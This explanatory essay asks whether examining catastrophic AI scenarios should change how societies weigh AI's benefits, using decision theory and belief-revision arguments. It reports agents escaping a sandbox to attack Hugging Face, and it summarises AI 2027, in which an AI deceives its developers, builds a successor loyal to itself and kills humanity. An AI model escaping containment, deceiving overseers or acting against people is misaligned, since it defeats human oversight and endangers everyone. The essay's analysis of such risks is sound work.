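# Whether examining catastrophic scenarios should change how societies weigh the benefits of AI

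## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence expect it to cure diseases and make the world much richer. Some of the same people think it could kill everyone. A society deciding how fast to develop AI has to weigh the expected benefits against this risk. People disagree about how much the worst possibilities should count, and about whether it helps to study them in detail.

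Specialists have argued about this for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide readership. The argument became fully public in September 2026.

### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed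 out that he was complaining that the companies' safety work cannot withstand the pressure around it, not that it is fake. Researchers see the hazard but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon's central claim was that the builders of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", though he attached no probability to this. He also said that many executives tone this down for the press, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

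Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), agreed with Coxon the next day. He estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, told the BBC the same day that the estimate was "not unreasonable", as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts.

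On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code, without being asked to. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He asked for capabilities to improve more slowly, with outside evaluators watching, but not for a halt. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him in public.

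In six posts on September 14, President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Vice President Vance took Amodei to be sincere, but told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein they should stop, and should not come to the government for regulation (full remarks in The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation*). At the end of the month he said that a machine takeover of the kind seen in films was "not gonna happen", but named cyberattacks as a danger already present (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance that the world ends by 2030 at 0%, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He is not a neutral witness, since demand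 for AI chips has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world. The people giving the warnings are not neutral either. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the extinction arguments "sci-fi" and said he suspected the laboratories of liking them because they help with recruitment.

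Other critics gave reasons that do not depend on anyone's motives. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that an escaped virus worried him far more. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that the insiders mean what they say and that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but he objected that nobody had explained with any sophistication how a hostile motive plus superintelligence would lead to the death of every human being. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argued that an AI powerful enough to end humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that if he was wrong, people would have comparably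 powerful AI systems to fight back with. He instead feared other people using AI to kill.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence itself. In an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, he argued that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to humans to machines. He said that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his case requires only that this trend pass the human level. His reply is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to stall, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

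Some of these positions conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggested. Huang's estimate of zero covers the years to 2030, and Hubinger's 10% runs to 2036, so a person could consistently hold both by placing all the danger after 2030. The warning to which Amodei attached a date was about damage to the internet, not extinction. The real dispute is over whether a capable, badly aligned system could plausibly kill everyone, and how soon.

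### Two questions

Amodei and Trump sound rather alike on the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post in which Trump wrote that AI would be the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil or the internet. Unlike Trump, Amodei adds a condition, that AI be "carefully wielded." He has also written at length about how AI could go wrong, which may explain the difference, though this comparison doesn't establish that.

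*Optimism after examination* is a favourable view of AI held by someone who has worked through the main catastrophic scenarios. Whether it differs from the optimism of people who have not, in strength, in content or in what it leads them to support, is a factual question. Comparing two famous men cannot settle it, because they differ in many other ways. The other people in the story don't show a clear pattern either. Pinker and Franzen have looked at the extinction scenarios and remain unworried by them. Coxon, who set off the alarm, described himself as optimistic that the laboratories could coordinate. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”* reported that, a week after resigning, he said going more slowly could bring the risk down to zero, though only with radical action. An answer would need evidence on how many people change their views once they meet the arguments,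 and how those views change.

The other question is normative, about whether examining catastrophes *should* change how a society weighs the benefits. No survey can answer it, because people may change their minds, or refuse to, for poor reasons. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that we tolerate the risks we are used to and fear new ones, which is why flying seems more dangerous than driving when it is not. The same tendency might explain why a month of reading about AI catastrophe made everybody gloomier, if it did, while stubbornness might explain a lack of any change.

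### The benefits and the catastrophes

The largest benefits that people claim for AI would come from *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Amodei lists most of them: cures for the major diseases, much faster economic growth, material abundance, and a revival of democracy and freedom. The medical claim is especially urgent because people die in every year that cures are delayed. Amodei's own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Amodei's claims are predictions, and he heads a company that sells the technology. The argument over catastrophe matters most if these predictions are roughly right, because a society that expected little from AI would have little reason to take serious risks for it.

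A *catastrophic scenario* is a described sequence of events by which AI leads to mass death, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm. In many scenarios, people do the killing and AI helps them. It might help a small group design a new pathogen, or help an autocracy repress its population permanently, a danger Amodei raised in an earlier essay that Semafor summarised. AI might also contribute to a nuclear war. According to Gulf News, RAND, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that safeguards in command systems prevented AI from bringing about the use of nuclear weapons at present, but that this could change if armed forces built AI into their chain of decision. In other scenarios, the AI pursues a goal of its own and harms people because they are in the way, not out of malice. Bostrom's old illustration is a machine assigned to make paper clips that turns the whole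 Earth into factories for them. Broad and Metz also mention a slower route, in which AI systems accumulate the world's economic resources and leave people without food, housing or medicine.

Only some catastrophic scenarios fall under *existential risk*, the probability of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Irreversible machine control of the world would count, even if everyone stayed alive. An attack that shut down power grids and banks for months would not, because people could rebuild.

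### Three meanings of "weigh"

People usually weigh a large benefit against an unlikely disaster by calculating *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The calculation needs a *baseline*, which is what would happen without the AI in question. In the baseline, people still die of diseases that AI might have cured, and other catastrophes remain possible. In a 2020 book, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic within a hundred years at about 1 in 30.

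Suppose a society can either deploy a powerful AI system or keep to the baseline, and count the baseline as zero. If deployment goes well, people gain 100 units of whatever they value. If it ends in catastrophe they lose 1,000. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of deploying is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 95 − 50 = 45,

which beats the baseline. With a 10% chance it is 90 − 100 = −10, which does not. The answer flips at 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. That figure is the *risk cutoff*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still has the higher expected value. All these numbers are invented, and people disagree badly about what should stand in place of the 1,000.

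A society that studies catastrophic scenarios might then weigh the benefits of AI differently because it has revised its estimate of the risk. For example, it might raise its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10% and decide against deployment.

It could also mean that the society puts a new value on the benefit itself. Perhaps the 100 units were mostly wealth, and the scenarios have persuaded people that a few companies would control most of it. They now think success is worth 40. The chance of catastrophe is still 5%, but the sum comes to 38 − 50 = −12. The value could also go up, for instance if people noticed that the promised medical advances would protect them against pandemics.

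It could also mean choosing a different policy. Suppose someone who has studied how the disasters unfold proposes a slower deployment that gives up 20 of the 100 units and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1%. Its expected value is 0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 69.2, against 45 for going ahead at full speed. The society has found a better option without revising the original 5% chance of catastrophe or the original 100 units.

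People who argue about whether catastrophic scenarios should affect policy often mean different things. Franzen thinks extinction is unlikely and has not changed that estimate in response to the warnings, yet he sees "tremendous value" in political agreements and industry cooperation on AI security. In his September essay, Amodei likewise keeps his predictions of cures and growth but asks for a different pace, though he had also become more worried.

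### Forecasts, scenarios and where the method came from

The 5% in the example had no stated basis, and some readers complained that the figures circulating in September had none either. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asked where the estimates came from and compared them to late-night talk in a student dormitory. Hubinger's figure is a *forecast*, a statement of how likely a future event is. He offered it as a personal opinion, without describing how the event would happen. Coxon admitted later that month that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios.

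*AI 2027*, which Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project and published in April 2025, tells a detailed story with two endings. In one, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this passage and cites alongside it Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. The story and the estimates need to be judged separately. One in five could be a sensible estimate even if every detail of the plot turns out wrong. A reader who thinks one in five is absurd may still learn from the plot that curing diseases doesn't prove an AI is safe, since the AI in the story does so before killing nearly everyone.

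*Scenario analysis* uses stories in that second way. It means working through several possible futures to test a decision, without claiming that any one of them will happen. The method developed around nuclear weapons. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at RAND, began writing out step by step how a war between the superpowers might start and escalate, and what the survivors would face. No one had fought such a war, so there were no records to calculate from, and Kahn thought planners who refused to picture it would plan badly. His critics replied that describing a survivable nuclear war so calmly made such a war easier to accept.

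The oil company Shell brought the method into business. Around 1970 its planners, including Pierre Wack, grew dissatisfied with forecasts that mostly extended the recent past, so they wrote several contrasting accounts of the oil market's future. In some, the producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. When that happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about what they would do. Wack later wrote that the hard part was getting managers to take the unwelcome futures seriously, and that a scenario was useless until it changed how they saw their business.

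## What a catastrophic scenario can and cannot rightly change

Wack wanted his scenarios to change how managers saw their business. Whether they should have is less obvious. An invented oil shortage is not an observation of the oil market, and the same is true of invented accounts of AI killing everyone. On one respectable view, a careful reader should finish such an account with the same opinion of AI they had before.

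### Why a story might change nothing

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people brought up a film or a novel more than half the time. He is one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, so he wasn't playing down the danger. He objected that a storyteller has to pick one line of events and fill in the details. A forecaster can put 30% on the hero carrying a sword and 20% on a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose. A title such as *The Matrix* then stands for dozens of guesses, with no probability attached to any of them. The need to entertain also affects which futures get told. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more likely than a war against robots that human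 heroes win.

Evidence for a claim is something we would be more likely to see if the claim were true than if it were false. Screenwriters wrote about murderous machines for decades before anyone could build a capable one, and they would have done so even if AI were going to be harmless. The existence of a frightening story is therefore almost no evidence that AI is dangerous.

Scenarios can provide evidence in two limited cases. If a well-informed author chose a plot because it was their best forecast, the choice is evidence in the way that any expert's opinion is, and Yudkowsky allows for this. The real events that a scenario draws on are evidence too. But a reader could get the opinion from an interview and the events from a newspaper, so the plot adds no further evidence.

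Probability theory supplies another reason for doubt. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), gives that name to a rule that mathematicians call the law of total expectation. Take the probabilities a person might hold after seeing some evidence, weight each by the chance of ending up there, and the average must equal the probability the person holds now. If H is the claim and E is the evidence,

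P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

This follows from the fact that H, if it is true, must be true either along with E or without it.

Suppose a government puts the chance that a new AI system ends in catastrophe at 5%. It asks a panel of specialists to go through a detailed scenario and look for a step that could not happen. It thinks there is a one-in-four chance that every step holds up, and in that case it would raise its estimate to 8%. Then it must also be ready to come down to 4% in the other three cases out of four:

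0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 4% = 2% + 3% = 5%.

If it planned to raise its estimate to 8% after a sound scenario but stay at 5% after a flawed one, its expected estimate would be 5.75%, so it should not be estimating 5% today.

Opposite observations can't both be evidence for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of the condemned. The court took a woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but it also took calm as proof, because witches were believed to put on a bold front. People can reason about AI in the same way, treating a system's misbehaviour as a sign of danger and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something. Good behaviour in tests may be very weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous system might also behave well. But it can't be evidence of danger unless misbehaviour would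 be evidence of safety.

Examining scenarios can still be worthwhile, because it can change a decision. In the earlier example, success was worth 100 units and catastrophe −1,000, so deployment at a 5% risk had an expected value of 45. Deployment is worth 12 at an 8% risk and 56 at 4%, so the government deploys whatever the panel finds. A more thorough study might have a one-in-four chance of raising the government's risk estimate to 14% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 2%. The average is still 5%, but at 14% deployment is worth −54 and the government would hold back. At 2% it is worth 78. A government that waits for the study and acts on it can therefore expect 0.75 × 78 = 58.5 units, against 45 if it deploys without the study. The study is worth the difference of 13.5 units, even though it leaves the risk estimate unchanged on average.

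### Possibilities missing from the list

All of that assumes the government had already considered the catastrophe and given it a probability. Yudkowsky states his rule for "a fixed proposition", and people can't assign a probability to something that has never occurred to them. *Awareness growth* means considering a possibility for the first time, rather than learning evidence about one already considered.

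Wei Dai, who writes on the same forum as Yudkowsky, made this the basis of a reply to him in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010). Dai agrees that fiction may provide little evidence but argues that it can provide insight. One main form of insight, in Dai's view, is a hypothesis the reader had not considered and should have given some real probability. People have plenty of use for such help because they can't instantly see everything that follows from what they know.

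Yudkowsky's own essay lends this some support. He thinks that when a question has a huge number of possible answers, finding the right one takes most of the work and checking it takes comparatively little. Films are a bad way to find it, in his view, because they present one absurdly specific answer for people to accept or reject. A commenter on Dai's post objected that in a sane world people would ask directly what could happen, instead of looking for answers in entertainment. That is a fair complaint about films, but Kahn and Wack were trying to ask that question directly.

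Economists have studied how beliefs should change when people discover new possibilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) distinguish several kinds of discovery. People may discover a new consequence, as Columbus did. He presumably allowed for shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, but he could not have allowed for an unknown continent. People may also discover a new action, as physicists did when they found a way to start a nuclear chain reaction, which was a new means of producing electricity and explosions.

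People may also discover a link between things they already knew about. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from the patients. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about yellow fever but didn't know that the bowls helped to cause it. Once people understood the connection, the Americans eradicated the disease there, which removed a major obstacle to the canal.

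Like that discovery at the hospital, a good catastrophic scenario can show that a benefit and a danger of AI come from the same source, and so arise in the same futures. An AI that understands biology well enough to cure most diseases also understands it well enough to design a new one, which is why the AI in *AI 2027* can do both. Once people see how the harm comes about, they may also see where to interrupt it, just as the discovery gave the hospital its first reason to try the easy remedy of emptying the bowls.

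### How much room to give the newcomer

When people add a new possibility to those they are considering, any probability they give it must come from the old ones, since the total must stay at 100%. Karni and Vierø argue that the old probabilities should all shrink by the same proportion, which preserves their relative odds. Someone who thought one outcome nine times as likely as another should still think so after noticing a third. This is called *reverse Bayesianism* because it reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which a person rules out possibilities and divides their probability among the rest in proportion.

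The rule rests on an assumption about choices. Suppose an official would rather fund a project that is useful if AI's benefits turn out large than one that is useful if they turn out modest. The official then learns of a possible catastrophe in which both projects would be equally useless. That is no reason to switch projects. If the official's preferences between such projects do not change, and the official otherwise maximises expected value in the standard way, the odds of large versus modest benefits must also remain the same.

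Karni and Vierø offer no way to work out how much probability a newly recognised possibility should get. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply starting probabilities either. That is true, but the gap matters a good deal here, because a scenario can add a catastrophe to the list of possibilities without indicating whether its probability should be 3% or 0.003%. People need evidence and judgement from elsewhere to decide that.

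### One example worked through

Suppose a society has thought only about the benefits of a new AI system. It expects large benefits, worth 100 units more than the baseline, with a probability of 90%, and modest benefits worth 10 units with a probability of 10%. The expected value of going ahead is

0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 10 = 91.

Then its officials work through a catastrophic scenario of a kind they had never considered. They judge that it would cost 1,000 units and, after taking advice, give it a probability of 3%. The two old outcomes share the remaining 97% in the old ratio of nine to one, which gives them 87.3% and 9.7%:

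0.873 × 100 + 0.097 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 58.3.

The scenario also shows the officials a point where someone could have stopped the disaster. A safeguard there would lower the value of every outcome by 5 units and halve the risk to 1.5%. The expected value with the safeguard is 69.6.

| What the society considers | Chance of 100 | Chance of 10 | Chance of −1,000 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
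| Benefits only | 90% | 10% | not on the list | 91 |
| Benefits and catastrophe | 87.3% | 9.7% | 3% | 58.3 |
| The same, with the safeguard | 88.65% | 9.85% | 1.5% | 69.6, after paying 5 |

These numbers are invented, and realistic ones would require a proper model of growth and extinction risk, such as the economist Charles Jones's. But these are still useful for distinguishing some things that people tend to confuse.

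The value of the large benefit stayed at 100. A cure for cancer is worth as much to a patient after the officials have read the scenario as it was before. The chance that anyone would live to enjoy the benefit fell from 90% to 87.3%, but this accounts for less than 3 of the 33 units lost, while 30 came from the catastrophe itself. Someone who leaves such an exercise feeling that the cures were never worth much has made a mistake, unless the scenario also gave them a reason to think worse of the cures.

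Including the catastrophe changes the assessment of the safeguard. A society that considered only benefits would have seen the safeguard as lowering expected value by 5, from 91 to 86. The officials don't need to be confident about the 3% to change their minds, because at these stakes a safeguard that halves the risk is worth adopting whenever the risk is above about 0.9%. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 8% should therefore both vote for the safeguard, even though they disagree sharply about AI.

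Another official might already have allowed 3% for disasters of this size, perhaps listed as "something terrible that we haven't thought of". This official's expected value was 58.3 before the meeting, and the story alone should not change it, because the 3% already covers the disaster it describes. If the official added another 3% for each story, ten stories could bring the total to 33% without anybody having learned anything about AI. But the official does learn about the safeguard, which raises the expected value to 69.6. Studying a catastrophe can therefore make a person who had the risk about right more favourable to going ahead, provided the society buys the safeguard.

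Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to include a line for "everything I haven't thought of" on the list. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), point out that to define it, a person would seem to need some grasp of the whole range of possibilities, which they lack. They accept that people may hold beliefs of roughly this form and deny only that rationality requires it. They also mention a more practical proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who base the probability of the unknown on how often a person has failed to think of relevant possibilities in the past. This seems a sensible habit for governments, which have plenty of experience of being surprised, even if the philosophical question remains unsettled.

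### When benefit and danger share a future

The calculation treated the catastrophe as a third outcome beside the other two. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion and contrast it with refinement, in which a person splits an old possibility into finer ones. If the scenario shows that only a very capable AI could cause the catastrophe, refinement describes the discovery better. The society had a 90% chance of getting a very capable AI and had assumed that this meant large benefits. It now splits the 90% into 87% for large benefits and 3% for catastrophe, and leaves the 10% for a less capable AI unchanged. The expected value is 87 + 1 − 30 = 58, almost the same as in the earlier calculation.

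The split changes the value of a breakthrough that makes a very capable AI certain. Under the original list, the breakthrough would have raised the expected value from 91 to 100. Now it also makes the catastrophe more likely. Given a very capable AI, the chance of catastrophe is 3 in 90, or 1 in 30, so the breakthrough raises the expected value only from 58 to about 63. If that chance were 1 in 10 instead, a very capable AI would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. That is worse than the modest outcome's 10, so the breakthrough would be bad news, as it would be at any risk above about 8.2%. Someone who hasn't noticed that the benefit and the danger both depend on a very capable AI will welcome every advance, even when the risk is above that threshold.

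### Doubts about keeping the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism works in the restricted settings its inventors had in mind, but they deny that it is a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, a man's partner tells him she will be working late, but he then sees her going into his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. The suggestion lowers his confidence in an affair relative to the possibility that the two are simply warm friends. He had been aware of both of those possibilities from the start, and it would be strange to insist that he keep their relative odds fixed, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

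Refinement can have the same effect. In another of their cases, a filmgoer with poor French and German wonders whether the local cinema will show a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. The owner is a simple man who probably picks films with easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. A defender of the rule could say that she had reasoned badly before, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have made the inference without the new distinction. They conclude that the old odds should stay fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones.

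Catastrophic scenarios often fail that condition. If the one in the example begins with a frightening accident, after which governments shut down most AI development for a generation, an official who had never considered a shutdown might raise the chance of modest benefits from one in ten to one in four. With the catastrophe still at 3%, the expected value drops to 45. If the scenario instead describes thousands of copies of an AI doing research day and night, the official might come to expect large benefits in 95% of the non-catastrophic futures, and the expected value would be 63. The official could therefore reach quite different verdicts with the same 3% chance of catastrophe, depending on which other beliefs the scenario changed.

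Defenders of the rule could say that the new possibility first takes probability from the old ones in proportion, and that the odds shift afterwards in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that would count as learning. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process at a different point. Responding to similar counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, he argues that we need an account of how awareness itself changes before we can say how probabilities should extend to the new possibilities. The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because an official can keep the old odds by default and check whether anything in the scenario bears on them before deciding whether to change them.

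### Readers who expect to be alarmed

Someone who has read about AI's benefits for years but never about its dangers might start a first serious book on the dangers and think, "I'll probably be more worried when I finish this." That expectation sounds sensible, even though it seems to break the rule about expected evidence.

Carlsmith (2023) shows in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that part of the conflict is a misunderstanding. The rule requires a person's future estimates to match their current estimate on average, but they can still expect to move in a particular direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them surer. The 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero balances the likely small rise.

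He also gives an example, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace, that fits AI more closely. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. You will probably pass the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. But there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will drop to zero, so the average is still 8%. In the same way, a person who thinks that superintelligence will probably arrive, and will probably turn out fine, can expect to grow more worried as it approaches.

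However, there is a limit to how much people can expect their worry to grow. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever rise tenfold. If a person at 5% gave themselves a 60% chance of reaching 10%, those cases alone would bring their average future estimate to at least 6%, which is more than the 5% they hold now. The limit is severe for people with extreme views. In Carlsmith's example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.00002% should see at most one chance in 10,000 of ever going above 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

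Many real readers break these limits, and Carlsmith has an explanation. Writing when GPT-4 was new, he imagined a person who was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". If it was, this person would put the chance of doom at 50%, and if not, at 10%. The overall figure ought to be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 was far off and hard to take seriously, so when asked in advance the person guessed that even a scary-smart GPT-6 would mean only a 20% chance of doom, and arrived at 18%. Such a person would agree to sell for $30, if GPT-6 did turn out scary smart, a ticket paying $100 in the event of doom, believing that it would then be worth $20. When the day came they would value it at $50 and be $20 out of pocket by their own reckoning. (How anyone would collect on the ticket is another problem.)

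Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a report on AI risk, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing machines that could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would justify, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

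A Bayesian would say that if the reader with the unopened book expects, on average, to finish it at 10%, they should move to 10% now. They can know that they have been neglecting one side of the argument without knowing its details. This works to some extent even for dangers the reader can't yet name. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who anticipate discovering consequences they can't yet imagine and who have beliefs about how likely such discoveries are. A reader who knows that there is a whole literature on AI catastrophe, and has read none of it, has good reason to reserve some probability for dangers they haven't thought of.

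But expecting to be more alarmed later is a reason to revise an estimate now only if the later judgement will be better. In Carlsmith's example, a person with a phobia of flying knows that once on board they will think a crash much likelier than they do now, but they would be wrong to adopt the higher figure in advance. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self about AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call. Readers have less reason to trust how likely an event seems just after they finish a gripping story, because vivid detail can make it feel likelier than it is.

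What the reader has neglected also matters. Someone who has thought only about cures and growth can expect the missing considerations to be mostly bad ones. Someone who has hardly thought about AI at all is missing the cures too, and someone who has read about extinction for ten years may have overlooked benefits and safeguards. Neither of these last two can tell, just from knowing that their list of considerations is incomplete, whether a fuller one would make AI look better or worse overall.

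Even people who have thought about both sides may not have both in mind at once. Carlsmith reports that his level of concern swings from day to day, and he relays Grace's suggestion that a person can keep only some of the evidence in mind at a time, so their answer depends on which evidence that is. A scenario may then change a reader's estimate by reminding them of something they knew but had left out. The reader should revise the estimate rather than keep the old one to look consistent. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and changing an earlier estimate when it was simply wrong.

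## How to choose scenarios and read them without distortion

A reader who becomes more worried after a detailed account of AI killing everyone may have noticed a danger they had overlooked. Or they may simply find the danger easier to picture. The two feel much alike, but only the first is a good reason to revise an estimate. Psychologists have measured the second effect since the 1970s, and their experiments support a fairly simple procedure for limiting it:

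1. Before reading, write down how likely the catastrophe seems and how large the benefits are likely to be.
2. Read a set of scenarios that includes good outcomes and the baseline, the world without the AI in question.
3. Break each scenario into steps and ask for the evidence at each one.
4. Estimate the risk and the benefit separately, then compare both with the first record.

The experiments concerned elections, floods, hospital patients and nuclear power. They indicate the direction in which people's judgement tends to err, but we can only guess how large the error is for a reader of AI scenarios.

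### A dark scenario and a bright one

*AI 2027* and Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* are a good pair to practise on because they assume much the same technology.

*AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By the autumn of 2027 a system called Agent-4 does most of that research, and the staff find signs that it is deceiving them. The news leaks, and a committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The story has two endings, depending on their decision. In one, they keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The government comes to rely on the successor, and robot factories spread until the AI no longer needs people. It then releases pathogens that silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them. In the other ending,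 the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. These systems stay obedient and the world becomes very rich, though only a handful of people control the systems.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is cleverer than a Nobel prize winner in most fields. He thinks they could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. That might mean preventing or curing nearly all infectious diseases, eliminating most cancers and doubling the human lifespan. Growing cells and running clinical trials would still take time, so he expects discoveries to come perhaps ten times faster, not a thousand. He says he takes the dangers seriously but mostly sets them aside.

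The two texts differ in form as well as mood. *AI 2027* is a story with dates and a crisis, while Amodei goes through the benefits subject by subject. Someone who reads both will probably remember the catastrophe as a series of events and the cures as a list, which gives the catastrophe extra weight only because of how it is presented.

### Writing down the first estimates

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 students shortly before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did, although they had learned nothing new about either man. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no further difference, so imagining it was apparently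 enough to produce the effect.

Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Imagining an event doesn't change every judgement about it, though. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. Imagining can also affect behaviour. In a later experiment, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when someone offered it to them.

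A reader of *AI 2027* imagines one future for an hour or more, in far greater detail than Carroll's students did. If they estimate the risk only afterwards, they can't tell how much the reading changed their view, because people are poor at remembering what they used to think. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, guarded against this in a scenario workshop on transport infrastructure. Two to six days before the workshop, when nobody had seen the scenarios, they asked each participant whether each proposed investment should go ahead.

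The first record has to define its outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which lists estimates as high as 99.99%, notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. A reader who writes 5% with extinction in mind, and 15% a week later with loss of control in mind, may not have changed their view.

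Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, recommends testing a prediction by choosing an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting to see. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting doesn't work well for a prediction that everyone will die. But Tetlock now helps to run the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe losses of that size and may learn something from them about larger ones. A reader could also write down their estimate of the chance that an AI-related accident or attack kills a thousand people by the end of 2028, and later find out whether they were too worried or not worried enough.

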